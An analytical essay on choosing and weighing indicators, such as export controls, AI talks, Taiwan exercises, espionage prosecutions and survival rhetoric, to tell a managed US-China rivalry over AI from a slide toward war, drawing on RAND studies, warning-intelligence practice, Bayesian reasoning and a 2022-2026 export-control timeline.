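# Indicators for telling managed rivalry from a slide toward great-power war over AI

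## What separates a managed rivalry from a slide toward war?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each regards the other as its chief competitor in the field. Each restricts what the other can buy, hunts for the other's spies, and is preparing its armed forces for a possible war in the western Pacific. They also trade heavily, and their presidents met three times between May and November 2026. It is hard to tell from any single event whether this is a rough but bounded competition or the early stage of a great-power war, because most events fit both.

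Analysts try to get around this by choosing indicators. An indicator (some call it a signpost) is an observable event or trend, chosen in advance, that should be more likely if relations are in one condition than if they are in another. The advance choice matters, since after a war almost anything that came before it looks like a warning. Five candidates suggest themselves for the rivalry over AI:

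- tighter export controls, meaning legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly AI chips, the machines that make them, and critical minerals
- the progress or suspension of official talks on AI, such as the dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September 2026
- Chinese military exercises around Taiwan
- prosecutions for espionage
- official language that makes AI a matter of national survival

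Most of these indicators track some form of hostility, which is a weakness because some very hostile pairs of countries never fight each other.

### Four conditions and how to recognise them

The table sets out the conditions that an indicator would have to tell apart.

| Condition | Meaning | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Managed rivalry | Hostile competition in which both sides accept some limits and relations recover after shocks | Governments keep to named limits, such as a tariff truce; replies roughly match the provocation; contacts and trade return to their earlier level within about a year of a crisis |
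| Mutual deterrence | Peace that rests mainly on each side's fear of the other's retaliation, with or without friendly relations | Both sides have nuclear forces that could survive a first strike; their troops avoid shooting at each other even when diplomacy has collapsed |
| Slide toward conflict | A process in which the two sides drop limits one after another and relations no longer recover after shocks | Agreements lapse and nothing replaces them; each crisis starts from a worse position than the one before |
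| Armed conflict | Direct fighting between the two countries' forces | Deliberate, repeated use of force; scholars usually speak of war only above a minimum number of battlefield deaths within twelve months |

The one-year limit is a convention, and others might reasonably choose six months or two years. The scholarly literature does not settle it. In *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries* (2021), Mazarr, Charap and colleagues found dozens of articles with "stability" in the title that never defined the word.

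A managed rivalry can also be a case of mutual deterrence. Deterrence explains why neither side attacks, and management concerns how they behave in the meantime, so two countries can have strong deterrence and hardly any management. The United States and Russia were in that position in 2019, according to Mazarr and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the armed forces. They found that all eight kinds of government policy they examined were pushing the relationship toward instability. Each government believed the other was trying to undermine its political system. Each side's ability to destroy the other with nuclear weapons was the main restraint on direct conflict, while shared aims against terrorism and Russia's dependence on an American-dominated world economy helped a little.

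The researchers expected matters to get worse, and in 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, but the United States and Russia have not gone to war. Presidents Trump and Putin met in China in November 2026 while the war in Ukraine continued, according to Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026). The hostility of 2019 was a warning of violence at the edge of the rivalry, but so far it has not been followed by direct war between the two powers. The same distinction matters when assessing Taiwan.

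Britain and Germany are the standard case of a slide that ended in war. Until 1889 they competed without much hostility. Britain and its colonies were the main destination for German exports, and Germany was generally Britain's second-largest export market. Then Kaiser Wilhelm II's government began to challenge British positions, and around 1901 and 1902 British observers came to see the new German fleet as a threat to the British Isles. Between 1905 and 1913 the alliances on each side hardened, and efforts to improve relations failed. That failure makes this a slide, because the two countries had recovered from earlier quarrels over trade and colonies.

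A slide toward war can also stop. China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance in 1950 and were fighting on their border by 1969. Relations then recovered over several decades, and China and Russia signed a treaty of friendship in 2001.

### How often rivals have gone to war

A 2021 RAND study, commissioned by the US Army, is the fullest attempt to find out what separates peaceful rivalries from the others. It reviewed theories of rivalry, listed rivalries since 1816 and looked for statistical patterns among them, and collected from the wider literature the factors that might keep a rivalry stable. It then checked those factors against historical cases, most deeply the Cold War, and applied them to American relations with Russia and China as of 2019.

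They concluded that a stable rivalry has two features. The first is a shared status quo: both sides accept, even if they dislike, some core of existing arrangements, such as each other's territory, the standing of each other's diplomats, or limits on especially threatening weapons. The second is what they call a resilient equilibrium, in which relations return after a shock to roughly where they were before. This depends on whether each government responds to provocations reliably and in proportion, and whether it can tell a minor move, or an act by the other side's ally, from the start of an offensive.

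Mazarr and colleagues report finding both features in every stable rivalry they examined, and that rivalries which became unstable consistently lacked them. But they also write that stability is ruled out "by definition" where no agreed status quo exists, so part of the match between features and outcomes comes from how they defined their terms, which makes the evidence weaker than it sounds. The two features are a useful description of what to look for, but nobody has shown that they cause peace.

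Behind the two features stand 21 factors in three groups:

- Eight are policies: having enough military strength to feel secure, restraint in using it, accepting the other side's legitimacy, competing only over peripheral issues, keeping channels of communication open, building personal relationships, controlling allies and proxies, and making and keeping rules.
- Eight are circumstances: the balance between attack and defence, the objective costs of aggression, domestic interest groups, the weight that each country gives to status, contests over resources, a common enemy, economic interdependence, and the means to respond in proportion.
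- Five are perceptions: whether one rival thinks the other wants to overthrow its political system or the international order, whether it believes it could counter an attack, whether it feels respected, whether it thinks extreme measures would cost too much, and whether the two understand each other well enough to avoid a disastrous mistake.

In this scheme, policies and circumstances matter only through perceptions. A government may dismiss a naval exercise in a calm year but, in a tense year, see the same exercise as cover for an invasion.

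Most of the five candidate indicators match one or more of the 21 factors. Exercises relate to military restraint, talks to communication, and export controls to interdependence and resources. Rhetoric about survival relates to the belief that the other side wants one's downfall. Espionage prosecutions fit least well. The closest factor is compliance with norms, but prosecutions may reflect more active policing as easily as more spying.

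The statistics cover 39 rivalries between 1816 and 2010. Each involved at least one great power, and neither side was more than twice as strong as the other at the start. In 28 of the 39, the rivals fought at least one war with each other.

| Rivalries | Number | Went to war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 28 | 72% |
| Over by 2010 | 34 | 26 | 76% |
| Began before 1946 | 32 | 25 | 78% |
| Began after 1945, as published | 6 | 1 | 17% |
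| Began after 1945, by subtraction | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The last two rows need explaining because the paper's claim that fewer than 20 percent of rivalries in the nuclear era led to war does not match its own figures. By those figures, 32 of the 39 rivalries began before 1946, and they include 25 of the 28 that led to war. That leaves seven later rivalries, of which three, or about 43 percent, led to war. One of the three is the United States and China, whose first period of rivalry (1949 to 1972) counts because of the Korean War. By elimination, the others are China and India, which fought in 1962, and China and Taiwan, which fought over offshore islands in the 1950s. War did become less common after 1945, but by much less than the claim implies.

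The three later wars all took place before China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, a pattern that is not obvious from the published table. No pair on the list went to war while both sides had nuclear weapons. That supports the idea that deterrence is the main reason nuclear-armed rivals avoid war, though there are very few such pairs. And India and Pakistan, which are not on the list, fought at Kargil in 1999 after both had tested nuclear weapons.

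The 72 percent figure covers whole rivalries, half of which lasted more than fifty years among those that had ended by 2010, so it is not the chance of war next year. Among pairs with different types of government, as the United States and China have today, war occurred in about 6 percent of the years. A long peace is weak evidence that war will not come, since 16 of the 28 first wars came more than twenty years after the rivalry began. RAND dates the present US–China rivalry from 1996. The danger per year was still greatest at the beginning, with six wars breaking out within the first five years, compared with eleven in the three decades from year 21 to year 50.

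Mazarr and colleagues then asked whether four well-known variables could tell the warring pairs from the rest.

- Territorial claims did not behave as most people would expect. Among finished rivalries, five of the six without any territorial claim led to war, but only three of the six with claims in more than 90 percent of years.
- Trade was no safeguard. Five of the six finished rivalries with substantial trade ended in war, although the counts in this part of the study do not add up either, so the ratio is a loose one.
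- The balance of power gave a mixed picture. Evenly matched rivals fought in seven of eleven finished cases, and rivals with a decisive imbalance fought in all five.
- Democracies did not fight each other in the sample, which is of no help for the United States and China.

The authors concluded that the exercise had not turned up "any promising signposts or predictors" of which rivalries would lead to war.

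This result does not count against the five candidate indicators. The four variables are slow background conditions, not events that appear weeks or months before an attack. The study did not statistically test export controls, exercises, talks, prosecutions or rhetoric, and it examined most of the 21 factors only through case studies. But the result does show that plausible explanations for war often fail when somebody counts the cases, and so far the five candidates also rest on plausible explanations.

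### The United States and China up to the end of 2026

When the RAND framework was applied to the United States and China in 2019, most of the eight policies had destabilising or mixed effects. Nuclear deterrence, the enormous damage a war would cause and economic interdependence were stabilising. The researchers thought it was too early to say whether the relationship could withstand a serious shock.

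Other researchers have been somewhat less worried about war but expect the rivalry to continue. In *Avoiding U.S.-China Competition Is Futile*, Heath and Thompson (2018) argued that proposals to defuse the competition don't address its structural causes, but that conflict is not inevitable and needlessly aggressive strategies would make things worse. (Thompson also compiled the list of rivalries from which RAND took its 39 cases.) *A US Perspective on the US-China Relationship* (2024) rates war as possible but unlikely because leaders in both countries badly want to avoid it. That is a reasonable point about intentions, but it is little help in predicting accidents, or what leaders would do if they came to think that waiting was the more dangerous choice.

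RAND has withdrawn a second study, *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025). A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) dated the study to October 2025 and described it as a call for a modus vivendi between Washington and Beijing. In July 2026 RAND's catalogue entry for it carried the notice "withdrawn for further review", and no reissue had been found by December. RAND's general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, describes such withdrawals as exceedingly rare and mentions research standards "or other reasons", but neither notice explains this case.

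Unofficial copies still circulate. In them Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025) set out six principles for stabilising an intense rivalry:

1. Both sides accept that they need some modus vivendi.
2. Each accepts the other's political legitimacy.
3. They work out rules for particular disputes, to last perhaps three to five years.
4. Neither develops weapons designed to strip the other of its defences and put its homeland at existential risk.
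5. They share some minimum idea of how world politics should be organised.
6. They maintain channels and institutions that help relations to settle after a crisis.

These are mostly more practical versions of the two features from 2021, and an observer can check several of them against events. But three researchers proposed them, and nobody should cite them as RAND's settled view while the withdrawal stands.

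On the surface, the events of 2026 look like a managed rivalry. Trump arrived in Beijing on 13 May for his first state visit to China in almost ten years. The same day, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, published a report on the "right way" for the two countries to coexist (Garcia, 2026, *Lost in Translation*). Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and the two met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for tariff cuts worth 30 billion dollars, a promise of better communication about the risks of AI, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In Shenzhen, Xi described building a "constructive China-US relationship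 of strategic stability" as a pioneering undertaking.

As of the start of December, the two presidents may meet once more, at the G20 summit due on 14 and 15 December at Doral, near Miami. In mid-November the American and Chinese foreign ministers discussed Xi's coming visit to Florida, according to Varela's *Xi Jinping asistirá en diciembre a la Cumbre del G20 en Miami*.

The truce and the tariff framework are limits that both sides have accepted. There is also some evidence of recovery after shocks, since the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite a new dispute over AI chips and a scandal about an alleged Chinese spy that had just brought down the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips. But these shocks were modest, with no collision at sea and nobody killed. Trump also told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, and stability that depends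 on two leaders may not outlast their time in office. Mazarr and colleagues found that bad relations between leaders can destroy the stability of a rivalry, but good relations cannot preserve it when other forces are undermining it. The trade truce will provide a firmer test in January, when the two governments have to renew it, replace it or let it lapse.

### A war over Taiwan need not be a war over AI

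The indicators could correctly warn of a war without showing whether AI had much to do with it. China's claim to Taiwan is far older than the competition over AI, and RAND's list dates the rivalry between Beijing and Taipei from 1949. Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain treat Taiwan, the South China Sea and technology as separate problems with separate remedies, so success on one would not guarantee success on another. They want to keep war over Taiwan hazardous and uncertain for Beijing while making Beijing comfortable with waiting. They also want both countries to contain the worst dangers of new inventions and give up the most extreme efforts to hold back each other's technological progress.

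A war can reasonably be called a war over AI if the government that started it would not have done so, or not at that time, without AI's effect on its calculations. The clearest case would be a preventive attack, in which a government strikes its rival's data centres now because it expects to be permanently weaker once the rival's systems mature. By contrast, a clash between patrol ships near a disputed reef that got out of hand would not be a war over AI, even if both navies used AI to choose targets.

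A war over Taiwan could be only partly about AI. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those used to train AI systems. A Chinese government could decide to invade for the sake of unification but choose the year because of chips. Each side's earlier demands, first targets, and reasons for no longer waiting would be better evidence of motive than public statements, since Beijing would speak of national unity whatever its reasons.

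The naval race between Britain and Germany did much to damage relations, and it pushed Britain toward France and Russia. Yet the war of 1914 started with a crisis in the Balkans, and Britain entered when Germany invaded Belgium. The naval race helps to explain why Britain fought against Germany, but not why the war began that summer. AI could play the same part between the United States and China, by deepening distrust and tightening alliances until a dispute about something else starts a war.

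An indicator may therefore bear on war or on AI but not both. Large exercises around Taiwan may raise the odds of war while revealing almost nothing about AI. A new ban on chip exports is clearly about AI, but it may have no bearing on whether fighting is about to start. RAND's historical rates have a similar limitation because they count wars from every cause. For a war over AI, they can serve only as an upper limit, probably well above the true rate.

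## What makes an indicator reliable?

Around 1948, American and British intelligence agencies began listing the steps that the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972), by an American analyst with more than twenty years' experience of these lists, explains how to use them and distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. An indicator is a step that an enemy should or may take in preparing for war, and an indication is information that the enemy is actually taking it.

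Grabo did not believe that ticking off items on a list would ever produce a warning. Even a major crisis with a national mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the listed steps, and intelligence agencies will observe a smaller fraction still. Some steps also matter far more than others, which a simple count ignores. Six tests help decide how much weight a sign deserves.

| Test | What an observer asks |
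|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | How much more probable is this during a slide than during a managed rivalry? |
| False alarms | How often does it appear although no conflict follows? |
| Missed cases | How often does conflict come without it? |
| Lead time | How long before the fighting does it appear? |
| Observability | Would an outsider see it, and soon enough? |
| Resistance to staging | What would it cost a government to fake it or hide it? |

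### How far one sign should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to revise an estimate when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. If the only two possibilities are a slide and a managed rivalry, the odds of a slide are its probability divided by the probability of a managed rivalry. Then:

*odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

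The likelihood ratio is the share of slide years in which the indicator appears, divided by the share of managed years in which it appears. If the indicator does not appear, the observer uses the shares of years without it instead.

The table compares two imaginary indicators for an observer who starts with a 5 percent probability (odds of 1 to 19) that a slide is under way. All the starting figures are invented.

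| | Common indicator | Rare indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of slide years in which it appears | 90% | 30% |
| Share of managed years in which it appears | 60% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio if it appears | 1.5 | 30 |
| The 5% estimate then becomes | about 7% | about 61% |
| Likelihood ratio if it is absent | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| The 5% estimate then becomes | about 1.3% | about 3.6% |

Suppose that out of 2,000 years, 100 belong to slides toward war and 1,900 to managed rivalry. The common indicator appears in 90 of the slide years and 1,140 of the managed ones, so only 90 of its 1,230 appearances, or about 7 percent, come during a slide. The rare indicator appears in 30 slide years and 19 managed ones, so 30 of its 49 appearances, or about 61 percent, come during a slide.

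Slides seldom happen without the common indicator, so a year without it is reassuring, but its presence is less informative. The rare indicator is useful mainly when it appears, because managed rivalries hardly ever produce it. Its absence means little, since 70 of the 100 slide years lack it too.

The rare indicator appears in only 1 percent of managed years, but 19 of its 49 appearances, or 39 percent, are in managed years. An official who hears only the first figure will trust the indicator too much.

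The 61 percent is the probability of a slide, which can stop before it reaches war. If one slide in five ended in war, the probability of war would be about 12 percent. RAND's counts of past wars cannot supply the starting figure of 5 percent, because they leave out the slides that stopped, which nobody has counted. An observer with several indicators can multiply their ratios together only if the indicators are independent of each other.

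### What an outsider can see, and when

Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson wrote a widely used textbook for analysts, *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010). Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides from Pherson's company, lists the same five qualities of a good indicator that the book explains:

- Observable and collectible: somebody can see it and keep reporting it over time.
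- Valid: it bears on the outcome in question and counts against at least one other explanation.
- Reliable: different people using the same method would record the same thing.
- Stable: it keeps its meaning from year to year, so that comparisons make sense.
- Unique: it measures one thing and, together with the other indicators, points only to the condition in question.

The indicator "rising tension over AI" fails the third test because two observers could easily disagree about whether it had happened. A new legal ban on selling a named type of chip passes it. But a yearly count of such bans may fail the stability test, since one ban can cover a single product and another a whole industry.

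The slides also describe a way to check a list of indicators. The analyst writes the possible futures across the top of a grid and the indicators down the side, then rates how likely each indicator is to appear in each future, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". Indicators with clearly different ratings go to the top, and those with few "unlikely" ratings come off the list. Comparing the ratings is close to using a likelihood ratio in words, but the last step can remove useful indicators. The analyst would probably drop the common indicator in the example because it is likely in both conditions, even though its absence cuts the estimate from 5 percent to 1.3 percent.

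Seeing no warning sign is much less informative when preparations are secret. If a step comes before 90 percent of attacks and never happens otherwise, but outsiders detect it only one time in ten, they will see it before only 9 percent of attacks. When they don't see it, their estimate of the chance of an attack should fall only from 5 percent to about 4.6 percent. Many of the most telling preparations for an attack on data centres, such as target lists and orders to cyber units, would be similarly hard to detect.

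It is hard to predict how long before military action a warning sign will appear. American agencies once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs, but most gave this up because of that difficulty, according to Grabo. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 and 21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7 and 8 May, then waited more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet Union made all its preparations in a few days. Reports may also arrive days or weeks late, so a step that looks new may have been under way for some time.

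A quiet spell before an attack can also mislead. Grabo notes that new signs may become scarcer in the last ten days or two weeks, once the attacker has finished the visible preparations. Anyone who watches only the latest news might conclude that the danger has passed.

Davis (2002), who had worked with the CIA's analysts since 1956, describes a dilemma about when to warn. If analysts wait for firm evidence, the warning usually comes too late to be useful, but if they warn without it, officials may not believe them. In *Strategic Warning*, Davis (2003) lists officials' memories of false alarms among the reasons they reject or delay protective measures. Besides prompting unnecessary precautions, a false alarm therefore makes the next warning less credible.

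### What a government would have to pay to fake it

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence governments use to judge each other into signals and indices. A signal has a meaning that the two sides have agreed on, openly or tacitly. Threats, diplomatic notes and friendly toasts are signals, and a government that intends to cheat can send them as easily as an honest one. An index is a statement or action that observers believe is tied to a government's real abilities or intentions. Intercepted private orders can be an index, and so can the movement of ammunition to the front. But observers can be wrong about the tie, and a government that learns what its rival treats as an index can try to manipulate it.

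James Fearon, another American political scientist, argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that governments know more about their own strength and willingness to fight than their rivals do, and often have reasons to misrepresent both. A threat is cheap talk if a government loses nothing by bluffing. Bluffers and serious governments will then make the threat about equally often, so the likelihood ratio will be close to 1 and the observer has little reason to change the estimate. A costly signal requires a sacrifice that most bluffers would be unwilling to make, so fewer of them send it and the ratio is higher.

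Fearon later described two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can sink costs by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops, whose cost it bears whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, for which it suffers only if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public promise that would be humiliating to break. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also carries a greater risk of war. An observer should treat such a promise both as evidence of what a government wants and as something that makes retreat harder.

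Grabo had reached a similar view of military build-ups from practical experience. Governments do not ordinarily pay for a large, sudden build-up unless they expect to use it, so she thought such a build-up was often the best single sign of intent, though never a certain one.

A state can intend to fight if necessary without going to war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States prepared to attack Soviet missile bases on the island, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles because, in Grabo's account, it thought an attack was likely. The preparations were an accurate sign that Washington was ready to use force, but a tally of past cases would count them as a false alarm because no war followed. Costly signals can prevent wars by showing the other side that a threat is real, which makes them appear less useful for predicting war.

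A government planning a surprise attack will try to send no signal, so the best indicators are the steps it cannot skip. Grabo writes that it has to supply its forces, move them or at least put them on alert, and order the attack.

A government's warning can be true, but it needs support from evidence that is more expensive to produce, such as a troop build-up. China's entry into the Korean War shows both kinds of evidence. On 3 October 1950, the Chinese government told the Indian ambassador that Chinese troops would enter Korea if United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided North from South. The warning could have been a bluff, and when President Truman met General MacArthur, his commander in Korea, on 15 October, both still thought intervention unlikely. Meanwhile, Chinese forces were massing in Manchuria, which was expensive and hard to hide. American intelligence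 was slow to accept the build-up and underestimated its size. The main Chinese offensive began on 27 November.

A government preparing an attack can also fake calm. Pherson Associates warn that targets learn which indicators analysts use and adapt to them. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) listed vulnerability to deception among the problems that had hardly changed since the Cold War. A government can easily keep holding scheduled talks for show, but shipping ammunition and blood supplies to the coast is much harder to disguise. It could, however, make such shipments several times without attacking, until observers stopped paying attention.

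### The shortage of wars to learn from

There may be no good way to measure these ratios for wars between nuclear powers. The Kargil war is one case, and the Sino-Soviet border fighting is a second if we count clashes too small for most definitions of war. Two cases are too few to show whether a sign comes before 30 percent of such wars or 90 percent. Older wars would provide a larger sample, but fear of nuclear retaliation may have changed how governments behave on the way to war.

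Grabo's cases have a related weakness. They help to show how often a sign comes before an attack but not how often it appears in ordinary years, and the ratio requires both. She found only about a dozen crises in twenty years worth studying as warning problems, and the ones she treated as classics all involved massive military preparations. Davis reports that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful strategic warnings, so the published record consists mostly of failures.

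Managed years are more plentiful, but there are still too few to establish how often a rare indicator appears in them. RAND dates the present rivalry between the United States and China back about thirty years. If an indicator had never appeared in that time, its true rate in managed years could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level and treating the years as independent. If the rare indicator's rate were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, its likelihood ratio would drop from 30 to 3, and its appearance would raise the 5 percent estimate to about 14 percent instead of 61, so such results are too uncertain to quote to the nearest percentage point.

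An analyst who calls an exercise alarming implicitly claims that it is more probable in a slide toward war than in a managed rivalry. Putting a number on the claim lets other people argue with it. Suppose two analysts agree that a new chip ban would appear in 80 percent of slide years, but one thinks such bans also appear in 60 percent of managed years and the other thinks 10 percent. For the first analyst, a ban is about 1.3 times as likely in a slide year as in a managed year, and for the second it is 8 times as likely. They disagree only about managed years, for which there are records to check.

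Those records can also rule out some indicators without any data on wars. If a sign appeared in 20 of 30 managed years, then, taking that record at face value, its likelihood ratio can be at most 1.5, because it cannot appear in more than 100 percent of slide years. This limit holds however plausible the reasoning behind the indicator. Past evidence is therefore much more useful for identifying weak indicators than for confirming strong ones. Estimates for rare indicators should be given as a range, such as 3 to 30, and a conclusion that holds only at the top of the range deserves little trust.

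Written judgments are also easier to correct. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, American analysts repeatedly reported that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. According to Davis, they assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, and this view was so widely shared that they rarely examined it. The CIA afterwards told its analysts to state such assumptions openly and to name signposts that would show when a judgment needed revision.

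Observers of the current rivalry can practise forecasting on questions that will be settled soon, such as whether the trade truce lasts past January 2027. A good record on those questions would be some evidence of judgment, but it would not prove that the same people can foresee a war.

### Do structured methods make analysts more accurate?

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends structured techniques, or step-by-step ways of organising an analysis, to help analysts deal with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. An unofficial summary of the indicators technique, *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, tells analysts to name the competing hypotheses, list the events they would expect under each, and review the lists regularly. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) recommends indicators to people who have followed one subject for so long that they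 may overlook small changes.

These are sensible reasons, but there is not much evidence that the methods improve accuracy. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report, found that none of the agencies they looked at in 2014 routinely measured the effect. The few relevant studies were old and disagreed:

- In 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College published two controlled experiments on structured hypothesis testing. Accuracy improved markedly in one and hardly changed in the other.
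- In 2004 the Mitre Corporation tested "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which the analyst looks for evidence against each explanation. It reduced people's tendency to favour what they already believed, but only among participants with no professional intelligence background.
- In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson objected that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several futures, not to predict one.

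In a later trial, reported in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who had just been trained in analysis of competing hypotheses did slightly worse than colleagues who had not. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up correctly, and then averaging them, cut the average error by about three-fifths. This supports recording judgments as numerical probabilities, because words like "alarming" can't be adjusted or averaged in this way.

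None of these experiments tested a list of warning signs for war. Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence papers, of which 18 used some structured technique and three used indicators. They judged that the 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, but they did not check whether the predictions came true.

People are also bad at forecasting events like war. According to *Limits of Prediction*, a paper on the CIA's website, intelligence analysts do well when they use sound methods to extend present trends but have trouble with breaks from the norm. Indicators do not remove this difficulty, because analysts draw them from precedents. Artner and colleagues count this as a drawback of the method, because precedents may or may not help analysts foresee a sudden change. A war over AI has no direct precedents, so analysts have to borrow every indicator from arms races, trade disputes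 and territorial crises, and its ratio may be different for a war over AI.

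## Do faster export controls mean that war is nearer?

Governments publish their export controls and date them, so outsiders can follow this indicator more easily than most. It is less obvious what they should count, because "faster" could refer to any of five things:

- New rules: the number that each government issues in a year. One rule may correct a definition while the next closes off an industry.
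- Firms listed: the number of companies that a government adds to its blacklists. On one day in December 2024 the United States added 140 organisations to its Entity List, whose members American suppliers may serve only with a licence, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). A single busy day can dominate a whole year's count.
- Breadth: the range of goods, services and countries that the controls cover.
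- Retaliation: whether the other side answers, and how soon.
- Time between moves: the gap between one major measure and the next.

### Four years of moves and replies

The current series of export controls began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* lists later American rules up to 2025. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) trace the Chinese measures on minerals.

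| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | Restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| August 2023 | China | Begins restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips; antimony follows in September 2024 |
| October 2023 | US | Covers more technologies and changes the performance limits for chips |
| 2 December 2024 | US | Adds controls on high-speed memory and chipmaking tools, and lists 140 organisations |
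| 3 December 2024 | China | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| January 2025 | US | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforces |
| April 2025 | Both | The US blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then relents in July; China controls seven rare earths after new American tariffs |
| 9 October 2025 | China | Extends its controls on rare earths and battery materials |
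| November 2025 | China | Suspends the October controls and the minerals ban after a trade truce |
| December 2025 | US | Agrees to license limited sales of the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip |
| July 2026 | US | Restricts some foreign-made robots |
| 5 August 2026 | China | Tightens controls on drones and drone parts going to the United States |
| 16 November 2026 | US | Announces limits on Chinese firms' use of AI chips in other countries |
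| 24 November 2026 | China | Extends the suspension of the minerals ban by two months |
| 30 November 2026 | China | Announces export licences for some advanced robots |

How quickly American chip controls are tightening depends heavily on which measures are counted. About a year passed between the big packages of 2022 and 2023. The next came more than thirteen months later, in December 2024, and the one after that almost two years later, in November 2026. By that count the United States has slowed down. If the AI Diffusion Rule and the H20 ban are also counted, there was a burst in early 2025 followed by a lull. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes American controls as expanding "in fits and starts", which seems about right.

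The controls have clearly become broader. Until November 2026 they applied to shipments of chips, and they now also cover the use of chips that never enter China. But the document that made this change also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Someone who simply counted new rules would record one and miss the repeal.

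In every year from 2022 to 2026, at least one side imposed a major new control. The recovery after the 2025 trade war supports treating those as years of managed rivalry. If they were, all five managed years had a major new control, and that observed rate implies a likelihood ratio of at most 1. Five years is a small sample, so the true rate in managed years could be as low as about 55 percent (at 95 percent confidence), which would allow a ratio of up to 1.8. Even then, a new control would raise an estimate of 5 percent only to about 9 percent.

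### Tightening during a summit

The November 2026 rule is an unusually direct test of whether tighter controls and good relations can coexist. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could legally rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains. Washington acted against this in two ways.

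The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with a parent company in, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China, but exempts American-owned companies that report their shipments.

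Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

China's commerce ministry responded the day after the announcement. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the ministry asked for talks but also warned, "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures." The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls.

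China could have retaliated by doing nothing, because its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), this brought it roughly into line with other parts of the truce, which expire on 10 January.

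The extension was a limited concession. Exporters still need licences, and the ban on sales to American military users remains in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research institute in Washington, told Voice of America. The previous suspension lasted a year, but the new one lasts only two months, so Beijing will soon be able to threaten the suspended ban again.

Even so, China showed restraint under provocation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington refrained from new technology restrictions and China let critical minerals flow. By that account, the United States broke its side of the bargain and China renewed a formal part of its own. The renewal does not guarantee that the minerals flow, however. American officials had been complaining about slow deliveries of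 rare-earth magnets, and AsiaOne reported that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. A government can retaliate by processing licences slowly without announcing it, so outsiders who count only announced measures may miss it.

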